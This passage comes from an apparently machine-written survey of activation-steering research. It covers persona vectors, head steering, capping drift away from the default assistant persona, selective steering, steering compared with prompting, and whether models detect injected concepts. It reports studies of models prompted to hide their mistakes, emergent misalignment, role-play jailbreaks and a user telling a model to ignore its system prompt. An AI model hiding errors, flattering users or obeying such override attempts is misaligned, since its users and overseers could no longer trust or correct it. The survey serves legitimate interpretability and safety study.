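Here f_i is the persona vector measured at the output of head i, and f_attention is the one measured on the whole attention output. The same three heads scored highest for every persona except hallucination in Qwen, where the best heads were in layer 19. When the team zeroed the highest-scoring heads under a prompt that called for the persona, trait scores fell sharply while coherence and MMLU scores held steady. Zeroing random heads had no such effect. The team concludes that three heads control the persona independently, which goes a little too far because the test removed heads from three layers in turn.

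To steer with these heads, they add αf_i to each head's output. This adds a fixed vector, α times the sum of the three W_i f_i, to the residual stream. So the method is still ordinary addition, but the vector is built from only three heads and is added before the layer's MLP instead of after it.

The team compared the methods by averaging the trait score each could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For suppression, a higher number means less of the trait. The first number in each cell is for adding the usual vector to the residual stream after the MLP, and the second is for steering the three heads. These are the lower of the team's two reported estimates.

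| Persona | Amplify, Qwen | Amplify, Llama | Suppress, Qwen | Suppress, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 2.0 → 2.3 | 2.6 → 6.1 | 98.6 → 100.0 | 42.5 → 99.8 |
| Sycophantic | 9.6 → 31.5 | 19.1 → 23.0 | 73.2 → 90.1 | 42.2 → 90.6 |
| Hallucinating | 26.0 → 59.8 | 27.3 → 25.6 | 33.6 → 62.6 | 13.7 → 89.2 |
| Humorous | 10.7 → 40.8 | 5.5 → 47.1 | 73.3 → 100.0 | 63.9 → 100.0 |
| Loser | 3.6 → 9.5 | 10.9 → 23.2 | 93.7 → 99.6 | 80.9 → 99.4 |
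| Passionate | 90.0 → 92.8 | 83.4 → 93.1 | 59.5 → 73.5 | 49.4 → 72.0 |

Head steering made suppression much more reliable, especially in Llama. It also made humour four to nine times stronger at the same standard of coherence. But it failed to amplify some traits. Neither model could become noticeably evil while remaining coherent, and hallucination in Llama got slightly weaker. Part of the gain came from steering earlier in the layer. Adding the whole persona vector right after attention raised the humour score in Llama from 5.5 to 20.1, and using only three heads raised it to 47.1.

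*Steer Like the LLM* provides separate evidence that the choice of vector matters. It compares trait scores on the persona vectors dataset at a fixed coherence of 80. On Llama-3.1-8B, a difference-of-means vector scored 49.8, while the best trained fixed vector scored 89.0. But on Qwen2.5-7B, the trained vectors did no better than the difference of means, which scored 74.8. A more flexible method that imitates the effect of a prompt scored 99.1 on Llama and 87.2 on Qwen.

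Head steering has other limits. When Izawa and colleagues amplified the harmful personas, it sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores more than residual-stream steering did. In two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B, the relevant heads were spread over several layers, so finding them would take more work. And the method still applies the same push to every token, whether or not the token needs it. (Methods that rotate a hidden state instead, keeping its length the same, change the form of the push.)

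### Capping movement away from the default persona

Developers often want a model to keep its normal character, which calls for an edit that does nothing most of the time. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built such an edit from a direction that separates a model's default persona from other characters. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the hidden states for each role. This direction, the Assistant Axis, is the model's mean hidden state in its default persona minus the mean over the roles it fully adopted.

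Steering away from the default end made the models more likely to take on other identities. When given the role of a debugger and asked its name, Qwen 3 32B normally identified itself as Qwen, a language model. With moderate steering, it identified itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose, so the artifacts here included a change of character as well as lower-quality output.

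Models also drift along this axis without steering. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model playing the user. Coding and writing mostly kept the models near their default persona, while therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness moved them away from it. The latest user message predicted where the next reply would fall on the axis, explaining 53–77% of the variation.

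Their remedy, activation capping, is a floor despite its name:

h_new = h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a threshold. If τ is 5 and a token's projection is 3, the bracket gives −2 and the rule adds 2v, which brings the projection up to 5. A token at 7 stays as it is. The rule had little useful effect at one layer, so the team applied it at layers 46–53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56–71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

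Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that ask the model to play a character who would help with something harmful. It did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings raised scores slightly. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65–89% of the time across the three models, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed after a 60% cut.

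The team chose the layers and threshold by their results on these same prompts and tests, which may make the trade-off look somewhat better than it would on new ones. They also reported no separate coherence score. The evidence on open-ended writing comes from a few long conversations replayed with capping. In one, the uncapped Qwen's response to a user who believed they had awakened the AI included "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The capped model's response was hedged and did not encourage the belief. Because the team reused the original user messages word for word, these replays can't show how a real user would have responded to the capped model.

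The best threshold was close to the average projection of ordinary assistant replies, so a good share of normal text probably falls below it and is also shifted slightly by capping. The benchmarks suggest that this does little harm. A more basic limit is that the axis measures how far a persona is from the default, not how harmful it is. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the default, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Capping can therefore restrict harmless role-play, and it cannot detect harmful behaviour from a model that is still close to its default persona.

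### Steering only the tokens that need it

Capping bases its threshold on the range of a model's usual behaviour. In April 2026, Herbster and colleagues instead learned a boundary between good and bad behaviour and edited only tokens on the bad side. They used system prompts to tell Llama-3.3-70B to hide its own mistakes or to be cold towards people in distress, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering.

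For each trait, they trained a logistic regression classifier on average hidden states from good and bad replies in 50 scenarios. The classifier supplies a direction v of length 1 and a boundary m. Write p for a token's projection v·h, and g for the distance between the two groups' averages along v. The three rules they compared are:

- **Constant addition:** h_new = h + αgv, for every token.
- **Target:** h_new = h + (s − p)v if p < m, otherwise no change. The target s is the good group's average plus α standard deviations.
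- **Mirror:** h_new = h + 2α(m − p)v if p < m, otherwise no change.

If the boundary is 0 and the target is 5, the target rule moves two tokens with projections of −1 and −3 to 5. The mirror rule with α = 1 reflects them to 1 and 3, so a token just on the wrong side of the boundary moves only slightly. The settings that worked best made these selective edits much larger. For honesty, the mirror rule used α = 4, which would move the two tokens to 7 and 21. The target rule used α = 36, which sets the target 36 standard deviations beyond the honest average. Those standard deviations come from averages over whole replies, which vary less than single tokens.

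The table shows the best setting for each rule. A judge model scored trait and coherence out of 100. The unsteered model scored 82.2 on MMLU.

| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt | 93 | 95 | – | 81 | 94 | – |
| Malicious prompt | 24 | 94 | – | 25 | 88 | – |
| Constant addition | 75 | 89 | about 69 | 78 | 87 | about 75 |
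| Target | 77 | 87 | 65.8 | 75 | 91 | 78.3 |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 78.9 | 71 | 95 | 82.1 |

All three rules restored most of the lost compassion, but none brought honesty back to the level of the good prompt. The coherence scores are similar partly because the team only considered settings that kept at least 90% of the good prompt's coherence. The rules differed more in how much they lowered MMLU scores. The mirror rule lowered them least but also had the weakest effect on both traits. For honesty, the target rule lowered them even more than constant addition did, because it also made large changes to the model's activations on much ordinary text.

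That problem didn't recur on Qwen3.6-27B, where honesty steering with the target rule kept MMLU within about 0.6 points of normal. But on that model the target rule raised honesty only to 66 and the mirror rule only to 54, while constant addition raised it to 80 with equally good coherence. Selective steering is therefore safer for general ability in most of these tests, but it isn't always the best way to change the trait.

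Much of the effect came from steering the prompt's tokens. When the team steered only the tokens of Llama's reply, honesty reached just 38–42 under any of the rules. Steering the prompt as well probably weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to answer.

Constant addition was also more likely to degrade the model's replies. At strengths of 4 and above, it lengthened Llama's compassionate replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. Over ten turns of conversation at its best setting, coherence declined, and the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18%. The mirror rule caused no such increase in repetition, and the target rule caused a smaller one.

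The team then tried toxicity, a trait they hadn't used in developing the rules. At a strength of 3, constant addition brought Llama's non-toxicity score from 19.6 to 85.0, close to the 89.2 of the good prompt. But on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers to general requests, the steered model beat the unsteered one only 6% of the time, when 50% would mean no loss. The target and mirror rules reached 83.1 and 79.0, with win rates between 44% and 53% at every strength. (The team measured toxicity at layer 26 and win rates at layer 29, so the two results don't come from exactly the same edit.)

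Enforcing a boundary on one trait can't repair a model whose character has changed in many ways. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which made it misbehave on unrelated questions too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%. Steering with the original model's honesty vector raised the fine-tuned model's score on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, from 46.2% to 79.4% with the target rule and 74.6% with the mirror rule, both above the original model's 56.3%. However, 24.2% of its answers were still misaligned under the target rule, and 20.8% under the mirror rule.

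## Steering compared with prompting for the same behaviour

A user can ask for most of the traits that persona vectors produce in a prompt. A prompt takes little effort to write, and developers train models to follow instructions, so steering needs some advantage over prompting to justify the damage it does. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, a system prompt easily beat steering. Larger comparisons from 2025 and 2026 mostly had the same result, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers choose the vector.

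### How AxBench scores a reply

*AxBench*, which a mostly Stanford-based team released in January 2025, compares ways of making a model bring a given concept into its answers. The concepts are labels that language models had written for SAE features, such as "references to rental services and associated equipment". The team tested two layers in each of two Google Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using 500 concepts per layer. For each concept and steering method, they generated replies to ten general instructions at 14 strengths. They used five of the instructions to pick the best strength and the other five to score it.

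GPT-4o-mini gave each reply three scores of 0, 1 or 2. The concept score measures how well the reply includes the concept, the instruction score whether it is on the topic of the request, and the fluency score whether it reads naturally. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which Louapre also used for the Eiffel Tower model. A reply with scores of 2, 1 and 1 gets

3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/1) = 1.2

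while a reply with scores of 2, 2 and 0 gets zero, although both have a plain average of 1.33. Without the fluency score, the team explains, a model could do well by producing fragments that relate to the concept and the instruction but make no sense to a reader.

In one example, the model had to explain natural selection while being steered towards the concept of enjoyable experiences. A model steered with an SAE feature began "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and praised the number of participants. It scored 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.2. A model steered too strongly with a trained vector wrote "A new and i. there so not of the" and continued in the same way. It scored 1 for the concept but 0 for both the instruction and fluency, so its overall score was 0.

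Some of the published scores look wrong. A reply about picnics and laughter that never mentions natural selection has full marks for the instruction and zero for the concept. (The example printed before it has the same three scores, so this may be a copying mistake.)

### The ranking

For prompting, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept, telling Gemma to mention it even where it seemed out of place. The fine-tuning methods were full fine-tuning, LoRA and LoReFT, which trains small adjustments to the hidden states of the prompt. ReFT-r1, the team's own steering method, trains one direction both to detect a concept and to produce it. The table gives the average overall scores, with the two layers of each model combined.

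| Method | 2B model | 9B model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.68 | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

A reply scores 0 overall if it gets a zero on any of the three measures, and at least 1 otherwise. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at least five in six replies steered with SAE features got a zero on at least one measure. With prompting, at least a quarter of the smaller model's replies did too. But leaving out the concept reduces the overall score to 0 just as writing gibberish does, so the ranking alone doesn't show that steered models write worse prose. Better evidence comes from varying the steering strength, since increasing it lowered the instruction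 score under every steering method.

The benchmark also puts SAE features at a particular disadvantage. If a label misdescribes its feature, steering with that feature produces something else and scores zero for the concept. Prompting and fine-tuning start from the label, so a wrong label doesn't lower their scores. AxBench acknowledges that poor labels explain part of the result. It also tested the features that best detected the concept in its training texts, but their average score was slightly lower, at 0.157.

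### Automatic steering on exam questions

In *Mind the Performance Gap* (February 2026), Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues measured how steering affects the accuracy of a model's answers. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. After the user types a behaviour, such as "be funny", the tool generates texts with and without that behaviour, finds SAE features that distinguish them, and calculates a value for each feature.

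The researchers tried 14 behaviours on 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well it showed the behaviour.

| Model | Condition | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | Unsteered | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama-8B | Prompted | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.25% |
| Llama-8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.28% |
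| Llama-8B | Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| Llama-70B | Unsteered | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama-70B | Prompted | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.88% |
| Llama-70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.42% |
| Llama-70B | Both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

These losses are much larger than those persona vectors usually caused on MMLU. One likely reason is that the models had to write out their reasoning before answering, instead of choosing a letter. Replies that never gave an answer in the required format also counted as wrong, so part of the drop reflects broken output rather than lost knowledge.

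According to the paper's introduction, median coherence was about 2 for both models when the researchers combined steering with prompting. That fits the 8B model's mean of 2.5 but not the 70B model's mean of 4.4. Adding a prompt to Auto Steer improved coherence and accuracy on both models. It also strengthened the behaviour on the 8B model, so anyone using Auto Steer on that model would do better to prompt for the behaviour as well.

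Prompting appears to do almost no harm in this table, partly because it changed behaviour so little. It raised the behaviour score by 0.2 on the 8B model and by 0.02 on the 70B model. Some behaviours had no room to increase. For example, ordinary answers to exam questions already scored 4.9 for being professional. Others, such as humour, were nearly absent without steering, and steering towards these tended to do the most harm. When the 8B model was steered to be humorous, its accuracy was 32.2% and its coherence score was 1.4. Steering it to be educational gave an accuracy of 24.7%, no better than guessing, while steering it to be concise still gave 60.8%.

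The abstract calls the trade-off fundamental, but the researchers tested only Goodfire's recommended strength and concede that a lower one might do less harm.

### Fifty behaviours

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (November 2025), Bas and Novak compared steering and prompting on 50 behaviours in five groups. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 with difference-of-means vectors, each built from 200 examples. Their prompts began with "You are", followed by a description of the persona. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100. The table gives the average trait scores for four of the groups.

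| Group | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results varied widely for the remaining group, style and formatting. Steering could produce double spacing, for example, but was often worse than prompting at producing capital letters.

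Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but can't supply the knowledge a role requires. This is plausible for public figures, because an impression of Marie Curie needs different facts at different points in a conversation, while a constant vector pushes the same way at every token. The explanation is less certain for the other groups because the study's results conflict. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, persona types reached some of the highest trait scores, while personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner. Only the poor result for public figures appears in both comparisons.

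Mean coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Relevance to the question was 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, Llama and a GPT model. These averages cover "all trials", and the experiments included steering strengths from 1 to 20, with coherence close to zero at the top of that range. If the averages include those runs, they understate how well steering performs at a sensible strength. The relevance score also penalises hallucination, so a model successfully steered to hallucinate scores lower.

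The distance between the positive and negative examples did not predict which vectors would work, as it had almost no correlation with the trait score (−0.045). Using more examples did help for a vegan persona, where a vector built from a larger dataset could be applied more strongly before quality collapsed.

### The dispute over SAE features

In May 2025, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* argued that AxBench had used the wrong features. The paper gives each feature an output score. To calculate it, the researchers strongly amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether the words associated with the feature's direction become likely to come next.

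One Gemma 2 feature with an output score near zero responded to the word "primary". Raising it far enough made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if every word followed "primary". Raising a hair feature with a high output score by a well-chosen amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair, but raising it further produced only the word "hair".

Discarding features with low output scores raised the researchers' AxBench scores from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of the 9B model (an 86% gain) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (a 21% gain). They describe a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to AxBench's published scores, which are lower than their own unfiltered scores. They suggest that different test instructions or an unstable judge may explain that difference.

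Filtering also raises the average by dropping concepts, which doesn't help someone who needs one of those concepts. *From Input to Output* (2026) allows for this by measuring performance across different shares of concepts kept. On the 2B model, its filter did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than the output score, which implies that filtering by the output score did slightly worse than not filtering. The unfiltered average was only 0.140, while prompting had scored 0.731 on the concepts for that model and layer.

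Jørgensen and Hansen replied more broadly in May 2026, changing both the features and their labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B, they measured how often it was active in each post and looked for a tag that matched this pattern. They kept tags with at least 50 posts, dropped features with very low output scores, and used the 50 best matches from each forum. They then clamped each feature at a strength chosen from values between 100 and 575.

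With labels from several forums, SAE steering scored roughly 0.6, about the same as AxBench's figure for LoRA. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with the features' old labels, the results were close to AxBench's original ones, so the gain came mainly from the choice of features and labels. The selected features beat random ones even with their old labels. Leaving out the output score or using less sparse SAEs made only a modest difference.

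The choice of layer probably contributed little to the gain. AxBench used layers 20 and 31, while Jørgensen and Hansen used 17 and 32. They developed the method on layer 32 and held out layer 17 as a check, and scores improved at both. They also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but AxBench describes choosing a strength for each concept, so this is unlikely to explain the gain.

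Jørgensen and Hansen say in their title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". SAEs did outperform difference of means, but the comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts, and they didn't run LoRA on the new ones. Prompting scored higher with the new labels than with the old, probably because a tag like "baseball" is easier to follow than many of AxBench's labels. LoRA might improve for the same reason. SAE steering still trailed prompting, and the method didn't work well on Llama 3.1 8B.

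Jørgensen and Hansen's results are a good answer to the claim that SAE features rarely produce the concept on their label. With the new labels, the gap between steering and prompting on the concept score mostly closed. The objection about coherence remains, and they themselves call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production. An average near 0.6 means that at least about 40% of replies scored zero on some measure.

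They also print seven randomly chosen replies, all with a fluency score of 1 out of 2. The steering strengths were chosen to make the effect visible. A model steered with a bird feature described Walt Disney as "a rather plain, mousey-looking bird". Another, steered towards China and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, recommended the sights of Beijing. The least damaged reply correctly gave the French for "good evening" and then warned against drinking too much.

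### Better vectors, and where prompts are weaker

Training a vector on example replies has brought steering closer to the performance of prompting than choosing better SAE features has. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used pairs of replies to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Their loss rewards the model for preferring the reply with the concept when they add the vector, and the reply without it when they remove the vector's direction from the hidden states. They also vary the steering strength at random during training.

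At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, their vector scored 0.892 on AxBench's concepts, compared with 0.322 for difference of means and 1.075 for prompting. A plain steering vector trained in AxBench had scored only 0.024 at the same layer. All three steering methods add one fixed vector to the hidden states, which means that much of steering's poor performance in AxBench came from the vectors used rather than from adding a vector. Prompting also led on the larger Gemma 3 27B, by 1.547 to 1.269.

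Steering worked better than prompting when the user tried to override the intended behaviour. Wu and colleagues gave models rules about what to avoid in their replies, either in a system prompt or by applying a trained vector in reverse. The user then told the model to ignore its system prompt. On Gemma 3 27B, the vector scored 0.734 for keeping to the rules while still answering fluently and on topic. The system prompt scored 0.275 when it came before the user's message and 0.135 when it came after. Larger models were more vulnerable to this attack, probably because they are better at following instructions, including instructions to disregard earlier ones. Without an attack, and on a different set of concepts, prompting suppressed concepts better than steering, scoring 1.258 against 1.031.

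## Models that correct or report their own steering

A steered model usually keeps producing what the steering pushes it towards. Occasionally, one stops, writes that its answer was a mistake and starts again, even though the software is still adding the steering vector at every token. Some models can also report an edit when asked. Both behaviours look like self-monitoring. Controls published in 2026 suggest that the text a model has already written is enough to trigger a restart, and researchers still disagree about how to interpret the reports.

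### Restarts in the middle of an answer

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate probability while they amplified an SAE feature for body positions. The model began its answer with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The steering still affected the new explanation, which included a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

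To measure how often this happens, the team used 38 requests for everyday explanations, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or solve a quadratic equation. They paired each request with random SAE features, excluding the 100 most active in the model's normal answers to it. They also excluded features with abstract labels, since it is hard to tell when an answer has drifted towards something abstract.

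The same steering strength has a much larger effect with some features than with others, so the team set it separately for each one. A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored answers from 0 to 100 on how well they addressed the request and avoided the feature's topic. The team aimed for a strength at which first attempts averaged 30, compared with about 90 without steering. The judge counted a new attempt only when the steered model explicitly started over, with words such as "Let me try again." In the probability example, the first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75.

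Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. In 3.8% of these answers, the last attempt scored higher than the first, so about half of the restarts helped. The rate of successful restarts was below 1% in four smaller models (Llama-3.1-8B and three versions of Gemma 2). No model restarted in 7,892 answers without steering. Vectors made from random Wikipedia articles produced successful restarts in 3.6% of 278 answers, so the effect isn't limited to SAE features.

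The gap between the models may not be due to size. The team steered Llama-3.3-70B 41% of the way through its layers, and three of the smaller models at about 60%. They chose the earlier layer partly because it gave clearer self-correction, and they suspect that steering earlier leaves the model more layers in which to correct the disturbance. The count also misses cases where a model returns to the subject without saying so. The team tried a second judge to detect these silent recoveries, but dropped it because its scores averaged 8.2 out of 10 on answers that a human rated 3.3.

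Restarts were most common at strengths just below the calibrated strength. Weaker steering left little to correct, while stronger steering made the text repetitive, even with a penalty on repeated tokens, and the model rarely recovered.

### Noticing an error and resisting the steering

A restart might mean that the model has detected a disturbance in its hidden states. Or the model may be responding to its own text, since a paragraph about lying down is a bad answer to a question about probability. To test which explanation was right, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers, made them the start of an unsteered model's reply, and let the model continue freely.

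| Condition | Answers with a restart | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, given an off-topic opening | 7.0–13.5% | about 95% |
| Steered throughout, same requests | 2–3% | about 50% |

The unsteered model had no steering to detect, so off-topic text alone is enough to cause a restart. It also restarted more often than the steered model and nearly always improved its answer, which suggests that steering makes a model worse at both noticing an error and recovering from it. (The steered rate is lower here than the 7.4% in the main test because the team needed long off-topic passages, which excluded requests where the model had corrected itself early.)

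It is harder to explain how the model then stays on topic while the steering continues. The only reason may be that a few sentences about probability make further sentences about probability more likely. The team tested this with 447 answers in which Llama had recovered. They gave the steered model an on-topic opening, written without steering and the same length as the corrected passage, and scored only the continuation. The continuations averaged 30.4, compared with 8.7 without an opening and 54.5 for the text Llama had written after its own restarts.

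On-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The team treats the other half as resistance that recent text doesn't fully explain, although they allow that the model's own correction may simply be a stronger cue than a generic opening. Selection could also explain some of that half. The restart had worked in all 447 answers, while the continuations of the supplied openings included both good and bad outcomes, so some gap would appear even if restarting gave the model no protection against steering.

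### Changing how often a model restarts

The team also looked for features that contribute to restarts. They paired normal answers with either the right request or a wrong one, and found 26 features whose activation differed between the two. Clamping all 26 to zero during steering reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers, so about three-quarters of the restarts remained. Successful restarts fell from 3.8% to 2.8%, and first attempts were about as good as before. Clamping random features with similar activity slightly raised the restart rate, to 7.9%, so the drop was specific to the 26.

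The 26 features don't form a clear error detector. About half were barely more active, if at all, on off-topic text than on relevant text, and one is labelled as responding to formal acknowledgements sections. On 20 new requests, ablating the 26 features reduced successful restarts from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of only about three answers, since each condition had fewer than 240.

Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic had a much larger effect. The share of answers with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and the share with a successful restart rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of the restarts still failed to help, so the instruction made the model try more often but did not make it better at recovering.

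Fine-tuning had a similar result. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on examples containing an off-topic passage, an acknowledgement of the error and a corrected answer. It was trained to produce only the corrected part, so that it wouldn't learn to go off-topic. The fine-tuned model restarted more often under steering, but no larger share of the restarts succeeded. The training involved no steering, so training under steering might still help.

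### Asking Claude about injected concepts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into them, then asked whether they detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added a steering vector for a word such as "dust" or "poetry" to the model's hidden states, starting just before the question and continuing through the answer. To compute the vector, Lindsey took the hidden state after "Tell me about" followed by the word and subtracted the average hidden state for other words.

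An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that has already written about dust could infer from its own text that something is wrong, as Llama could with body positions. A report that comes first has to depend on the hidden states.

Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best in the study. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the concept was injected about two-thirds of the way through its layers. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the standard released models reported one. In some failures, the report came too late. For example, when "amphitheaters" was injected in a later layer, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and then broke off with "wait, that's odd" and reported the concept.

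At high strengths, the injected concept dominated the answer. When "dust" was injected, the model described a faint speck of dust as if it were there, and when "vegetables" was injected, it wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Golden Gate Claude's claim to be the bridge was a similar failure. Stronger injections often produced garbled text, so the model could report a concept only when the injection was strong enough to notice but too weak to control the whole answer.

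Lindsey tested whether injections simply made the model more likely to say yes, and found no such effect on unrelated questions whose answer was no. Random vectors produced reports in 9 of 100 trials, but only when they were much longer than the concept vectors that worked best. The explanation in the prompt helped a great deal. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

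These results support only the conclusion that a change in a model's hidden states can cause the model to report the change accurately before any of its text reveals it. They don't support the descriptions that came with the reports, such as a thought feeling "overly intense". Lindsey warns that such descriptions may be invented.

### Detecting an injection without identifying it

In larger tests, open models often named the wrong concept when they reported an injection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of cases, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of its wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple".

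The study concludes that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. On this account, a model names the injected word correctly because steering makes it more likely to say that word. The detection rates exclude incoherent answers, and the study kept settings in which as few as 5% of answers at some layers were coherent. A high rate may therefore describe only a small share of all injections.

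Some of the reports may also reflect a tendency to say yes. In 29% of trials at one of the better settings, Qwen said it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported real injections more often, but at many other layers it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection. In Llama-3.1-8B, this tendency may explain all of the reports. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" just as much on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater.

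*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives evidence of a more specific process in Gemma 3 27B. Some features in the later layers normally push the model towards answering "no", and injections make them less active. When the researchers restored the most important of these features to their normal values during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Ablating the features that pushed most directly towards "yes" had no such effect, which is hard to explain if injections merely encourage agreement.

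Detection rates may be low partly because models are trained to deny having thoughts. Removing the direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false reports from zero to 7.3%. Adding a vector trained to improve detection raised the rate by 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false reports.

### Training a model to detect steering

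In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to say whether someone had added a concept vector and to name the concept. They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false reports on trials without an injection.

Detecting an injection did not help the models resist it. In a second test, the researchers steered five of the models towards a chosen wrong answer to each of 150 factual questions. The table shows how often each model detected concept injections and how often steering produced the wrong answer, before and after the detection training.

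| Model | Detected, before | Detected, after | Wrong answer, before | Wrong answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

Steering worked better on every model after the training, partly because the trained models remained fluent. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, and an incoherent answer can't contain the chosen error. The trained model still wrote clearly under the same steering, but often gave the wrong answer.

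The training also harmed the models. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU and from 82.8% to 13.0% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Applying only 90% of the weight change did not reduce detection, and it raised the two scores to 58.0% and 33.2%. Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of a set of harmful requests before the training and 23% after it, even without steering.

The trained models learned to detect only some kinds of steering. Gemma detected most vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as those used in training, but only 1% of vectors from a method that produced quite different directions, and no random ones. Rivera and Africa infer that it learned to recognise a family of directions rather than anomalies in general. The training encouraged this, because one in eight examples contained a random vector, which the model was supposed to reject. The results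 show that fine-tuning can teach a model to report a familiar kind of edit, but provide little evidence about what models can do without such training.

### The three-way test

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (May 2026) objected in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Lindsey's test can't show what the models are detecting. The test has only normal and injected trials, so a model that detects anything unusual scores the same as one that specifically detects changes to its hidden states. They added "gaslight" trials, which have no injection but use a prompt telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept and must mention that concept in every reply.

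When the only choices were an injected thought or none, Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 10.9% of real injection trials, 48.5% of gaslight trials and no normal trials. Singh and colleagues then added prompt manipulation as a third choice. The table shows Llama-3.1-70B's answers under one of the two wordings they tried.

| Actual condition | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" | Answered "neither" |
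|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.7% | 22.3% | 66.1% |
| Injection | 40.2% | 37.6% | 21.5% |
| Prompt manipulation | 17.3% | 27.7% | 55.0% |

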